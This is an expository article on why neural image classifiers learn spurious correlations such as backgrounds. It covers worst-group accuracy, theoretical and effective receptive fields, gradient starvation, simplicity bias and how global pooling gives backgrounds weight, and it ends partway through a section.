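# Why Neural Networks Learn Spurious Correlations, and What Limiting the Receptive Field Does About It

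## What are spurious correlations and receptive fields?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably in other data. Neural networks that classify images, sounds or medical recordings often learn such links and then fail when conditions change. For example, a network for chest X-rays may work well at the hospital that supplied its training images and badly at another. One proposed architectural remedy is to limit the receptive field, the region of the input that can influence any one internal feature, so that a feature computed at a lesion cannot also depend on the lesion's surroundings. How much this helps depends largely on where the misleading cue lies and how much of the image a network has to combine to detect it.

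### Spurious and core features

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and most waterbirds in its training set appear over water while most landbirds appear in front of forest. Both the bird's shape and plumage and the background then predict the label. The bird's appearance is a core feature because it belongs to what the label names and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in this dataset but may not in another. A decision rule built on a spurious feature is called a shortcut. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting skewed datasets, defines core features causally, as those that determine the correct label, and spurious features as those that correlate with it mainly through peculiarities of the dataset.

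A feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) paired classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with visual features that a network used to recognise them. Human annotators judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs spurious. Flowers are core for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore", so ignoring the background can't be right for every task.

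### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a benchmark, the Waterbirds dataset. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of test images with the same mix. Most people would take that for success, but the classifier would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

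Worst-group accuracy exposes this. The tester divides the test images by label and spurious feature, which gives four groups here, and reports the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with standard training, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted the training images perfectly in all four groups, so the training scores did not reveal the problem. The average stayed high because it weighted each group by its share of the skewed training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points.

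Newer models have the same problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, fine-tuned CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models pre-trained on images paired with text, and measured worst-group accuracies of 72.6% and 70.3% against averages of 88.8% and 86.9%. (Their test set balances the groups, so these averages already reflect part of the failure and are not directly comparable with the 97.3% above.) When the training set contained no exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell to 23.8% and 19.4%. An extra round of pre-training, which trained the network to represent an object the same way on many random backgrounds, raised worst-group accuracy above 90%. The failure is therefore avoidable, at least when someone knows that the background is the spurious feature.

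The same masking affects other measures of reliability. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets included the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

Group scores can also help identify the cue behind a classifier's errors. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images in which the bird was filled in, leaving only the background. The classifier scored 90.6% and 97.3% on two of the groups and 30.3% and 34.5% on the other two. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the background was pushing the classifier towards the wrong answer in the weaker groups. When the classifier received only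 the bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to first name the spurious feature and label the test images for it. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this work by ranking the images within each class by how strongly the spurious cues appear, then comparing accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on images where the cues were weak.

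### Convolution, stride and global pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one unit in a new grid called a feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image. With a 3×3 kernel, each unit depends only on a 3×3 neighbourhood in the layer below. Where the kernel extends past the border, most networks pad the missing positions with zeros.

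The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. With a stride of 1 the kernel visits every position, and with a stride of 2 it visits every other one, which halves the width and height of the feature map. Neighbouring units in the new map correspond to positions two steps apart in the old one, so every later kernel spans twice as many pixels of the original image.

After the last convolution, the network has a vector of feature values at each position of a coarse grid. Global pooling merges these vectors into one by taking the mean, the maximum or a sum with learned weights, and a final layer converts the result into class scores. Because pooling covers the whole grid, the final decision can depend on the whole image, however small each feature's receptive field is. Even a BagNet, a convolutional network that scores small patches separately and averages the scores, uses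 every patch. Limiting the receptive field restricts which pixels a single feature can combine before pooling.

### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can influence it at all. The architecture fixes its size, whatever the network learns. Along one dimension, the width after layer $n$ is

$$RF_n = RF_{n-1} + (k_n - 1) \times J_{n-1}$$

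where $k_n$ is the width of the kernel in layer $n$ and $J_{n-1}$ is the product of the strides of all the layers before it. The calculation starts from a single pixel, with $RF_0 = 1$ and $J_0 = 1$. Three 3×3 layers with strides 1, 2 and 1, followed by a 1×1 layer, work out like this:

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
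| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2×1 = 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 + 2×2 = 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 + 0×2 = 9 |

The stride of layer 2 affects the receptive field only after that layer, so the 3×3 kernel in the next layer adds four pixels instead of two. The 1×1 layer adds nothing because it only mixes features at a single position, which makes it useful for building a deep network with a small field.

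Papers index the strides differently. *Receptive Field Regularization Techniques for Audio Classification and Tagging* (Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer, 2021) uses the same recurrence, but with a cumulative stride that includes layer $n$ itself. Taken literally, that version gives 11 pixels instead of 9 for the third layer above, so it helps to check the convention before comparing formulas.

In most standard networks the theoretical receptive field is very large. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated 195 pixels for AlexNet, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Where a network has parallel paths whose outputs line up, the widest path determines the size. Images for such networks are usually a few hundred pixels wide, so in the later designs each final feature can depend on the entire image. Across these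 networks ImageNet accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of field size. This suggests that wide fields help, but the networks also differed in depth, width and much else, and Araujo, Norris and Sim call for experiments that vary field size alone.

### The effective receptive field

Pixels inside the theoretical receptive field do not all have equal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by counting paths. In one dimension, three layers with kernels three pixels wide and stride 1 have a field seven pixels wide, and the number of paths from each pixel to the top unit is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths.

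As layers accumulate, this profile approaches a Gaussian. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly. For 20 such layers, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but Luo and colleagues' formula for equal weights gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels. The part of the theoretical field that noticeably influences the unit is called the effective receptive field.

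Researchers can measure the effective receptive field with backpropagation, the procedure that networks already use in training to work out how each value affects the output. They pick one output unit, set the gradient there to 1 and at every other output unit to 0, and propagate it back to the input. The value at each pixel is then the derivative of the unit with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the unit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Averaging these values over many inputs gives a map of each pixel's influence. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, Luo and colleagues found an effective field about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, so the effective field depends on learning as well as architecture. Koutini and colleagues adapted the method to audio, using unseen test recordings as inputs and taking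 four standard deviations of the gradient map as the width.

Any such width depends on the chosen cut-off, and a derivative describes only the response to small changes, so a strong cue outside the effective field but inside the theoretical one can still affect the unit. Only the theoretical field guarantees that inputs outside it cannot affect the unit. In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, Le and Borji (2017) instead use "effective receptive field" to mean the whole region that can influence a unit, which is called the theoretical field here.

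### Self-attention

In vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, the theoretical receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer instead of growing layer by layer. The design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A self-attention layer then compares every pair of patches, computes a weight for each pair, and updates each patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the patches. A patch in one corner can therefore influence a patch in the opposite corner after one layer.

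A trained transformer does not necessarily use all of this access. Each layer has several attention heads that compute their weights independently, and the average distance over which a head gathers information is roughly analogous to receptive field size. In the lowest layers of the original model, some heads covered most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports the same mixture in the lower layers and only global heads in the higher layers.

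### Four kinds of spurious cue, by spatial extent

Several papers sort spurious cues by size. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) contrasts small marks such as watermarks with global cues such as the pasture behind a cow, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) distinguishes localized cues from diffuse ones. For receptive fields, it is more useful to ask how far the cue lies from the object and how large a region a unit must cover to register it than to consider size alone. A hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, for example, is tiny but may lie hundreds of pixels from the lesion.

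**Distant objects and backgrounds.** This category includes the water around the bird and many medical cues. For example, chest X-ray collections often include patients who have already been treated for a collapsed lung and have a chest drain visible in the image. A network can learn to detect the drain, and Boland and colleagues point out that it then does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. A narrow receptive field keeps the drain out of features computed far enough away from it, but features computed at the drain still detect it, and global pooling passes them on.

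**Position in the frame.** In a toy dataset from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), stars always appear in the top right or bottom left quarter of the training images, and moons in the other two. Location therefore predicts the label as well as shape does in training, but not in the test images, where both shapes can appear anywhere. A convolutional network can use this cue even though it applies the same weights everywhere, because the zeros added around the border mark where the image ends. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies this padding as the key source of position information. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zeros supply more of it than other common kinds of padding, and that it can survive global average pooling. A unit receives this signal only if its receptive field reaches the border,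 so position is a long-range cue for any object near the middle of the frame.

**Image-wide properties.** Contrast, brightness, exposure and compression affect the whole picture. Many such properties can be estimated from almost any patch, but some, such as a gradual darkening towards one side, require a comparison between distant parts. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image models and found traces of camera type and image processing in their internal representations, often from differences that people cannot see. In one test, they masked the central 95% of each photograph and used a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer out of nine. Its accuracy exceeded 20% with every model pre-trained on images and text, and 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance. When such traces correlated with the labels,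 they also affected predictions about what the picture showed.

Some spurious cues are small local patterns, such as surface texture and the fine noise of a sensor or scanner, which fit inside a few pixels and may repeat across the whole image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) lists reliance on texture over shape as a known example of shortcut learning. *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021) describes a check for the noise cue in computed tomography (CT) scans. The check subtracts most of the anatomy, averages the remaining uniform patches into a 30×30 image of pure noise, and enlarges that image to the classifier's input size. If the diagnosis can still be predicted from it, the prediction depends at least partly on the scanner or the hospital's scanning practice. No practical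 limit on the receptive field removes such a cue, because any field wide enough to register a lesion also registers the noise on top of it.

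## Why does training favour a spurious feature over the real one?

Gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the current predictions are. The size of the change depends on how much adjusting that weight would reduce the loss now, not on whether the feature behind it will still predict the label at another hospital. The network can therefore learn an easily detected spurious feature faster than a more reliable core feature. Once the spurious feature correctly predicts the labels of most training examples, little error remains from which the network could learn the core one.

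### A worked example with two features

Two input features are enough to show this. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ has size 1 and is always right, so $x_c = y$. The spurious feature $x_s$ has size 3 and is right 95% of the time, so it equals $3y$ for a majority of the examples and $-3y$ for the other 5%, the exceptions. Size here stands for how strongly a feature registers in the model's input. Logistic regression, which amounts to a network with no hidden layers, computes a score $f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts the sign of $f$. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. At each step, the weight of a feature $x$ grows by the learning rate (the step size) times the average over all examples of

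$$\frac{x\,y}{1 + e^{yf}}$$

The factor $1/(1 + e^{yf})$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, that probability is 0.5 for every example, and the averages are:

- core feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- spurious feature: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

These averages are the gradients (strictly, the negative gradients, since training goes downhill). The spurious weight starts out growing 2.7 times as fast as the core weight, although the spurious feature is less accurate. Its size more than makes up for its errors. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole dataset in every step, training continues like this:

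| Step | Core weight | Spurious weight | Probability of correct label, majority | Probability of correct label, exceptions | Gradient for core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 88% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 96% | 17% | 0.08 |
| about 230 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 98% | 50% | 0.05 |

The last column shows the effect on the core feature, whose gradient is 0.5 at the start, with 0.475 of that coming from the majority. After ten steps the majority's contribution has dropped to 0.11, because the model already classifies those examples fairly confidently, mostly thanks to the spurious feature. The examples still contain information about the core feature, but gradient descent changes the weights only in response to error, and the model now makes little error on them. If the core feature were the only input, its weight would reach about 1.7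 by step 60 instead of 0.76, and the model would classify every example correctly from the first step.

The model gets the exceptions badly wrong, so they keep pushing the core weight up and the spurious weight down, and after about 230 steps the model classifies them correctly. The spurious weight persists, levelling off near 0.49, while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps.

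This recovery requires training examples in which the spurious feature is wrong. If the feature were right on every training example, its gradient would be exactly three times the core feature's at every step, and the weights would keep that ratio however long training lasted. The model would then misclassify every test example in which the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class.

### Gradient starvation

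The name for this effect comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features "starving" rarer ones of gradient so that the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theorem. They studied very wide networks whose output is almost a linear function of their weights, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. In this setting, a "feature" is a direction in the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights, and it has a strength $s$ and a response $z$, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2:

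$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy when feature 1 is stronger and the two features are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both. The proof covers the case of two classes and two features, with a penalty on large weights.

They also showed the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units. The network had to separate two groups of points in a plane, naturally divided by a curve. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to use horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods made no difference. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights restored the curved boundary. This supports the proposed mechanism, because in the theory this penalty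 removes the coupling between features.

### Skews and margins

On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent with logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. In the two-feature example, that classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) pointed out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using the same set-up with general values for size and reliability. Why, then, do real networks keep using backgrounds when an object's shape would always give the right answer?

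Earlier explanations usually assumed that the core feature was noisy or hard to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out both causes by studying tasks in which the core feature is always right and a linear classifier can use it, and they found that classifiers still failed. In one task, a linear classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image also had a two-valued "colour" that was correlated with the class in training and reversed in testing. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. Nagarajan and colleagues traced such failures to two skews in the data, one statistical and one geometric, and showed that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

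The table above shows the statistical skew. Training stops after a finite number of steps, and when few examples break the spurious correlation, the weight on the spurious feature is still large at that point.

The geometric skew remains even if training never stops, and it arises because a model with many inputs can memorise individual examples. Suppose the two-feature example has 100 training examples, 95 in the majority and five exceptions, and each also has a random detail of size 10 that no other example shares. The max-margin classifier now gives the core and spurious features the same weight, about 0.21, and puts small weights on the random details to correct the remaining errors. It fits all 100 examples with a margin 2.2 times as wide as the core feature alone would give, because using the large spurious feature for the majority and memorising the five exceptions takes smaller overall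 weights than doing without that feature. A new exception has a different random detail, so its score in favour of the correct label is only 0.21 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.42, and the model gets it wrong.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcut learning to this preference for wide margins. In the paper's linear experiments, the model used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted the rest. Training loss ended around one billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor solution, but test accuracy was below chance when the shortcut reversed. This account differs from that of Nagarajan and colleagues mostly in emphasis, since it looks for the cause of failure in the training objective rather than in the properties of the dataset. Both accounts fit the Waterbirds result, in which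 a network fitted every training image and still did badly on its worst group.

### Simplicity bias and availability

Both features in the worked example are equally simple, because no classifier using either one alone can do better than a single threshold. In most real cases, though, the core feature is more complicated than the spurious one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. They found that simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find models that use the features needing few pieces, was extreme.

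In their best-known test, Shah and colleagues used images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard convolutional networks on these images, then shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, but shuffling the digits scrambled the networks' scores completely, even though one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

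A second test is closer to the usual problem, in which the spurious feature is less reliable than the core one. The simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and several complex features, each needing six pieces, predicted it perfectly. Small fully connected networks reached 100% test accuracy when the simple feature was missing. When it was present, they relied on it alone and reached about 95%, so adding the simple feature lowered their accuracy even on the same kind of data they were trained on. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. These datasets are artificial, though, and the claim that real spurious features are usually the simple ones was a hypothesis. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) objected that the field depended on such datasets because it had no general definition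 of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer.

Hermann and colleagues instead describe each feature by its predictivity, how well it indicates the label, and its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability includes size, which matters in the worked example but not in a count of boundary pieces. They varied the two properties independently and found that high availability can outweigh low predictivity. Their theory also implies that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) inevitably has a shortcut bias, whereas a linear network does not.

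Later work has complicated that result. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, which makes the two hard to separate in practice. On Waterbirds, the availability measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### The XOR result and the delay to core features

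Most of the older proofs concern linear or nearly linear models and leave open whether the same thing happens when a network has to learn its features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that it does in one such case, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In their model, each input is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network must learn to combine them. The third value agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

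The proof follows a two-layer ReLU network through three stages:

- In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
- That weight then grows exponentially. The core weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but from a head start smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this stage the network's predictions depend entirely on the spurious input.
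- For the rest of training, the network is confident about the majority and the gradient for the core weights is exponentially small. This is starvation again, in a network that is not linearised.

As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even after the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, a small initialisation and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$.

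With a fixed share of exceptions the outlook is better. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, some units began to pick up XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified model with one hidden unit, in which the core weight grows at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

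This gives 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up at 1%.

Experiments had already suggested such a delay. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built datasets that let them set the complexity of the core and spurious features separately, for example by making each one the parity (the product) of a chosen number of ±1 inputs. Simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the core feature more, and even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, above which training time rose sharply. But given unlimited fresh data, the network learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious one agreed with it 99% of the time.

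This is consistent with the XOR theorem, because 1% is still a fixed share of exceptions, but it suggests that the problem in practice is often a lack of training time and data. Qiu and colleagues found that, on limited datasets, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

Learning the core feature also doesn't erase the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of hidden units learned the two features, and that the spurious group kept its weights after the core group formed. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations. With another family of features, the network learned both at once. This is a problem for remedies that identify the exceptions by assuming that the network always learns the spurious feature first.

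### One to three examples can be enough

So far the spurious feature has been present throughout the training set. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, instead added an artificial pattern to only a handful of training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then measured the share of test images for which adding the same pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a set threshold (0.1 with ten classes). With the strongest pattern, fixed random noise across the image, this share rose significantly after only one to three training images were altered. Small, compact patterns generally had less effect.

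Three images contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so the amount of error a feature removes does not obviously explain this result. However, the pattern is a perfect predictor in every training image that contains it. The network may use it to fit those particular images, much like the private details in the margin example. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the effect, as did adding random noise to the inputs.

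### Which layers encode the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked where in a network the damage from a spurious feature occurs. They divided each of four image architectures into six consecutive blocks and trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data with a misleading cue. The cue was a digit watermark on small photographs, the background in Waterbirds, or a link between gender and hair colour in portraits of celebrities. They compared the hybrids' errors on clean test images to separate encoding, the extent to which a block makes the spurious feature available to later blocks, from forgetting, the extent to which it loses information about the core feature.

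Skewed training raised the error of a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%, and no single block was responsible. The encoding built up gradually over the first five blocks, whose shares rose from 7% to 35%. Forgetting came much later, with 29% in the fifth block and 67% in the final layer. A final layer trained on clean data would therefore have removed about two-thirds of the extra error, so much of the information about the core feature had survived almost to the end. This agrees with the finding that networks often learn both features and then weight them badly.

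Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise the pattern as shallow layers encoding and deep layers forgetting. The evidence supports this order well, but "shallow" is imprecise. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of the watermark occurred in the second and third blocks. For the link between gender and hair colour, 59% to 65% occurred in the fifth block in all four architectures. A remedy that freezes or retrains particular layers would therefore need to be adjusted for both the cue and the architecture.

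### Is simplicity bias inevitable?

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that simplicity bias comes largely from the architecture, especially the activation function, which is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Many other papers have treated the bias as a consequence of gradient descent itself. Teney and colleagues replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with a flexible curve and adjusted its shape over many short training runs, so that networks using it would do well on a chosen validation set.

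One experiment used images that combined a digit with a small photograph, a ten-class version of the test by Shah and colleagues. A ReLU network relied only on the digit, so it scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The same kind of network relied more on the photograph when its activation function was tuned for photographs. Since the training procedure was otherwise the same, gradient descent alone can't explain the ReLU network's preference for the digit.

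The bias is still hard to overcome. The tuned networks were less accurate on the photographs than a network trained with the photographs as the only clue to the label, and with enough training they drifted back to relying mainly on the digits. Tuning also required validation data in which the digit was uninformative, so someone had to know which feature was spurious. For ordinary image classification, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU was already close to the best choice. Their result is compatible with the theorem by Hermann and colleagues, which concerns ReLU networks specifically. Simplicity bias looks like a strong default of common architectures. Designers can weaken it, but so far only in small networks and when they know the spurious cue in advance.

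### Do high learning rates reduce or increase shortcut use?

Two papers from 2025 report opposite effects of raising the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues) found that higher rates made networks rely less on spurious features, across several datasets and architectures, up to the point where training became unstable. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi) found that higher rates made all three types of network tested rely more on a shortcut.

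The datasets differed in their share of exceptions, which probably matters. In the artificial datasets of Barsbey and colleagues, between 2.5% and 10% of the training images were exceptions. Suhail and Sethi had none, because they placed a small white square at a position that always matched the class.

Exceptions are central to Barsbey and colleagues' explanation. High learning rates quickly make a network's outputs larger and its predictions more confident. While the network still relies on the shortcut, it is then confidently wrong about the exceptions, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. In the worked example, the exceptions account for 42% of the loss after ten steps. Doubling both weights at that point would leave every predicted class the same but raise the exceptions' share to 90%, so the next steps would mostly correct them. In the experiments, the peak share of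 the loss from exceptions during training correlated strongly with accuracy on balanced test data.

When the shortcut is always right, that correction can't happen. In the two-feature model without exceptions, the weights keep their ratio of three to one at any learning rate, so the increase Suhail and Sethi observed must have another cause. They suggest that fast training settles on the easiest pattern, but their evidence is weaker because they give no figures for the learning rates or the size of the effect.

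*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers some indirect support for Barsbey and colleagues. In its analysis, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while the noisier steps of small-batch training favour the core feature. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut use in an experiment with coloured digits, whereas noise in the images increased it. The theory assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks exist, and it uses squared error, so it doesn't test the explanation based on confident mistakes under cross-entropy. A more direct test would train the same network at several learning rates while raising the share of exceptions from zero.

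## Why do networks pick up background and long-range cues?

Gradient descent favours features that are easy to extract and greatly reduce error early in training. Many backgrounds supply such features, but this preference does not explain how they influence a decision about an object. A wide receptive field gives a network more features that can fit the labels by chance. Global pooling gives large backgrounds a lot of weight, deep layers mix background information into the features computed at the object, and the edges of the image provide information about position. Narrowing the receptive field changes some of these effects much more than others.

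### More features that fit by chance

Suppose a training set has $n$ images with two equally common labels, and a network could compute $m$ yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the label. If each feature behaves like a fair coin toss on each image, it matches every label with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of perfect matches is

$$m \times 2^{-n}$$

With 10 million features and 20 images, about ten irrelevant features would fit the training set perfectly by chance. With 30 images, the expected number falls to about 0.01. But a network can also put weight on features that fit imperfectly. With 100 images, a perfect match is practically impossible, yet about 390 of the 10 million features would still agree with at least 70 of the labels.

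A wider receptive field raises $m$ because each unit can combine more of the input. If we count only features that compare two pixels, a unit with a 33×33-pixel field has 592,416 possible pairs, and a unit that covers a whole 224×224 image has about 1.26 billion, roughly 2,100 times as many. Each extra image halves the number of perfect chance matches, so about 11 more images offset this increase. Perfect chance matches are therefore mainly a danger with very small datasets.

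Real features are not independent, since neighbouring pixels have similar values and many units respond to nearly the same pattern. The expected number of matches stays the same, but the matches come in clusters. If the 10 million features were really 10,000 groups of 1,000 copies, only about 1% of 20-image training sets would contain a perfect match, but each of those would contain at least 1,000. The images are not independent either. Twenty scans from two machines may be equivalent to far fewer than 20 independent coin tosses, which makes a chance match more likely than the formula gives.

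### Large backgrounds outweigh small objects

Many classifiers take the mean of the final feature vectors and pass it to a linear layer. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses this to show that an image's score for a class is the average of the scores that the same layer would give at each position. If an object fills a share $p$ of the positions, the score is

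$$z = p\,\bar z_{\text{object}} + (1-p)\,\bar z_{\text{background}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the positions in each region. When the object fills 10% of the positions, the background has nine times its weight at equal strength per position. Suppose each position on a waterbird favours "waterbird" by 5 points and each position on the land behind it favours "landbird" by 1 point. The total is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so the network answers "landbird", although the evidence at the bird is five times as strong.

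Training does not automatically correct this. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, point out that the loss depends only on the total score, so it does not favour evidence from the object over evidence from its surroundings. They measured the background's share of contributions to the score, ignoring sign, in a ResNet-50. It was 46% on a version of Waterbirds, 32% on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, and 69% on 15 ImageNet classes chosen for their strong context. In one picture of a baseball player, 61% came from the playing field. Birds occupy a small part of the Waterbirds images, so the 46% implies that positions on the bird contributed more on average than positions around it, but only enough to roughly balance the background's larger area.

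Averaging can also hide an object that the network has detected. Karjauv tested five classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for such networks. The classifiers labeled between 4% and 23% of the images correctly, but in 31% to 57% of the images, the correct class had the highest score in at least one position. One position out of many is a lenient standard, so better pooling would not necessarily recover all those images.

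The problem also arises when a network combines patches through attention instead of taking their mean. In the transformer ViT-B/16, a "class token" uses attention to collect information from all the patches. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found errors in which many patches indicated the right object but the class token did not. In 98.7% of these errors, the right class was among the token's top five. A rule that chose between the top two classes partly by how compactly their patches clustered raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. However, Bersch and colleagues measured this gain on the same images they had used to tune the rule.

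A narrower receptive field does not change this weighting.

### Background information inside the object's features

Even if a network used only the features at the object, instead of pooling features across the image, the background could still affect its prediction. Most standard networks have wide receptive fields, so the feature at the bird can already depend on the water.

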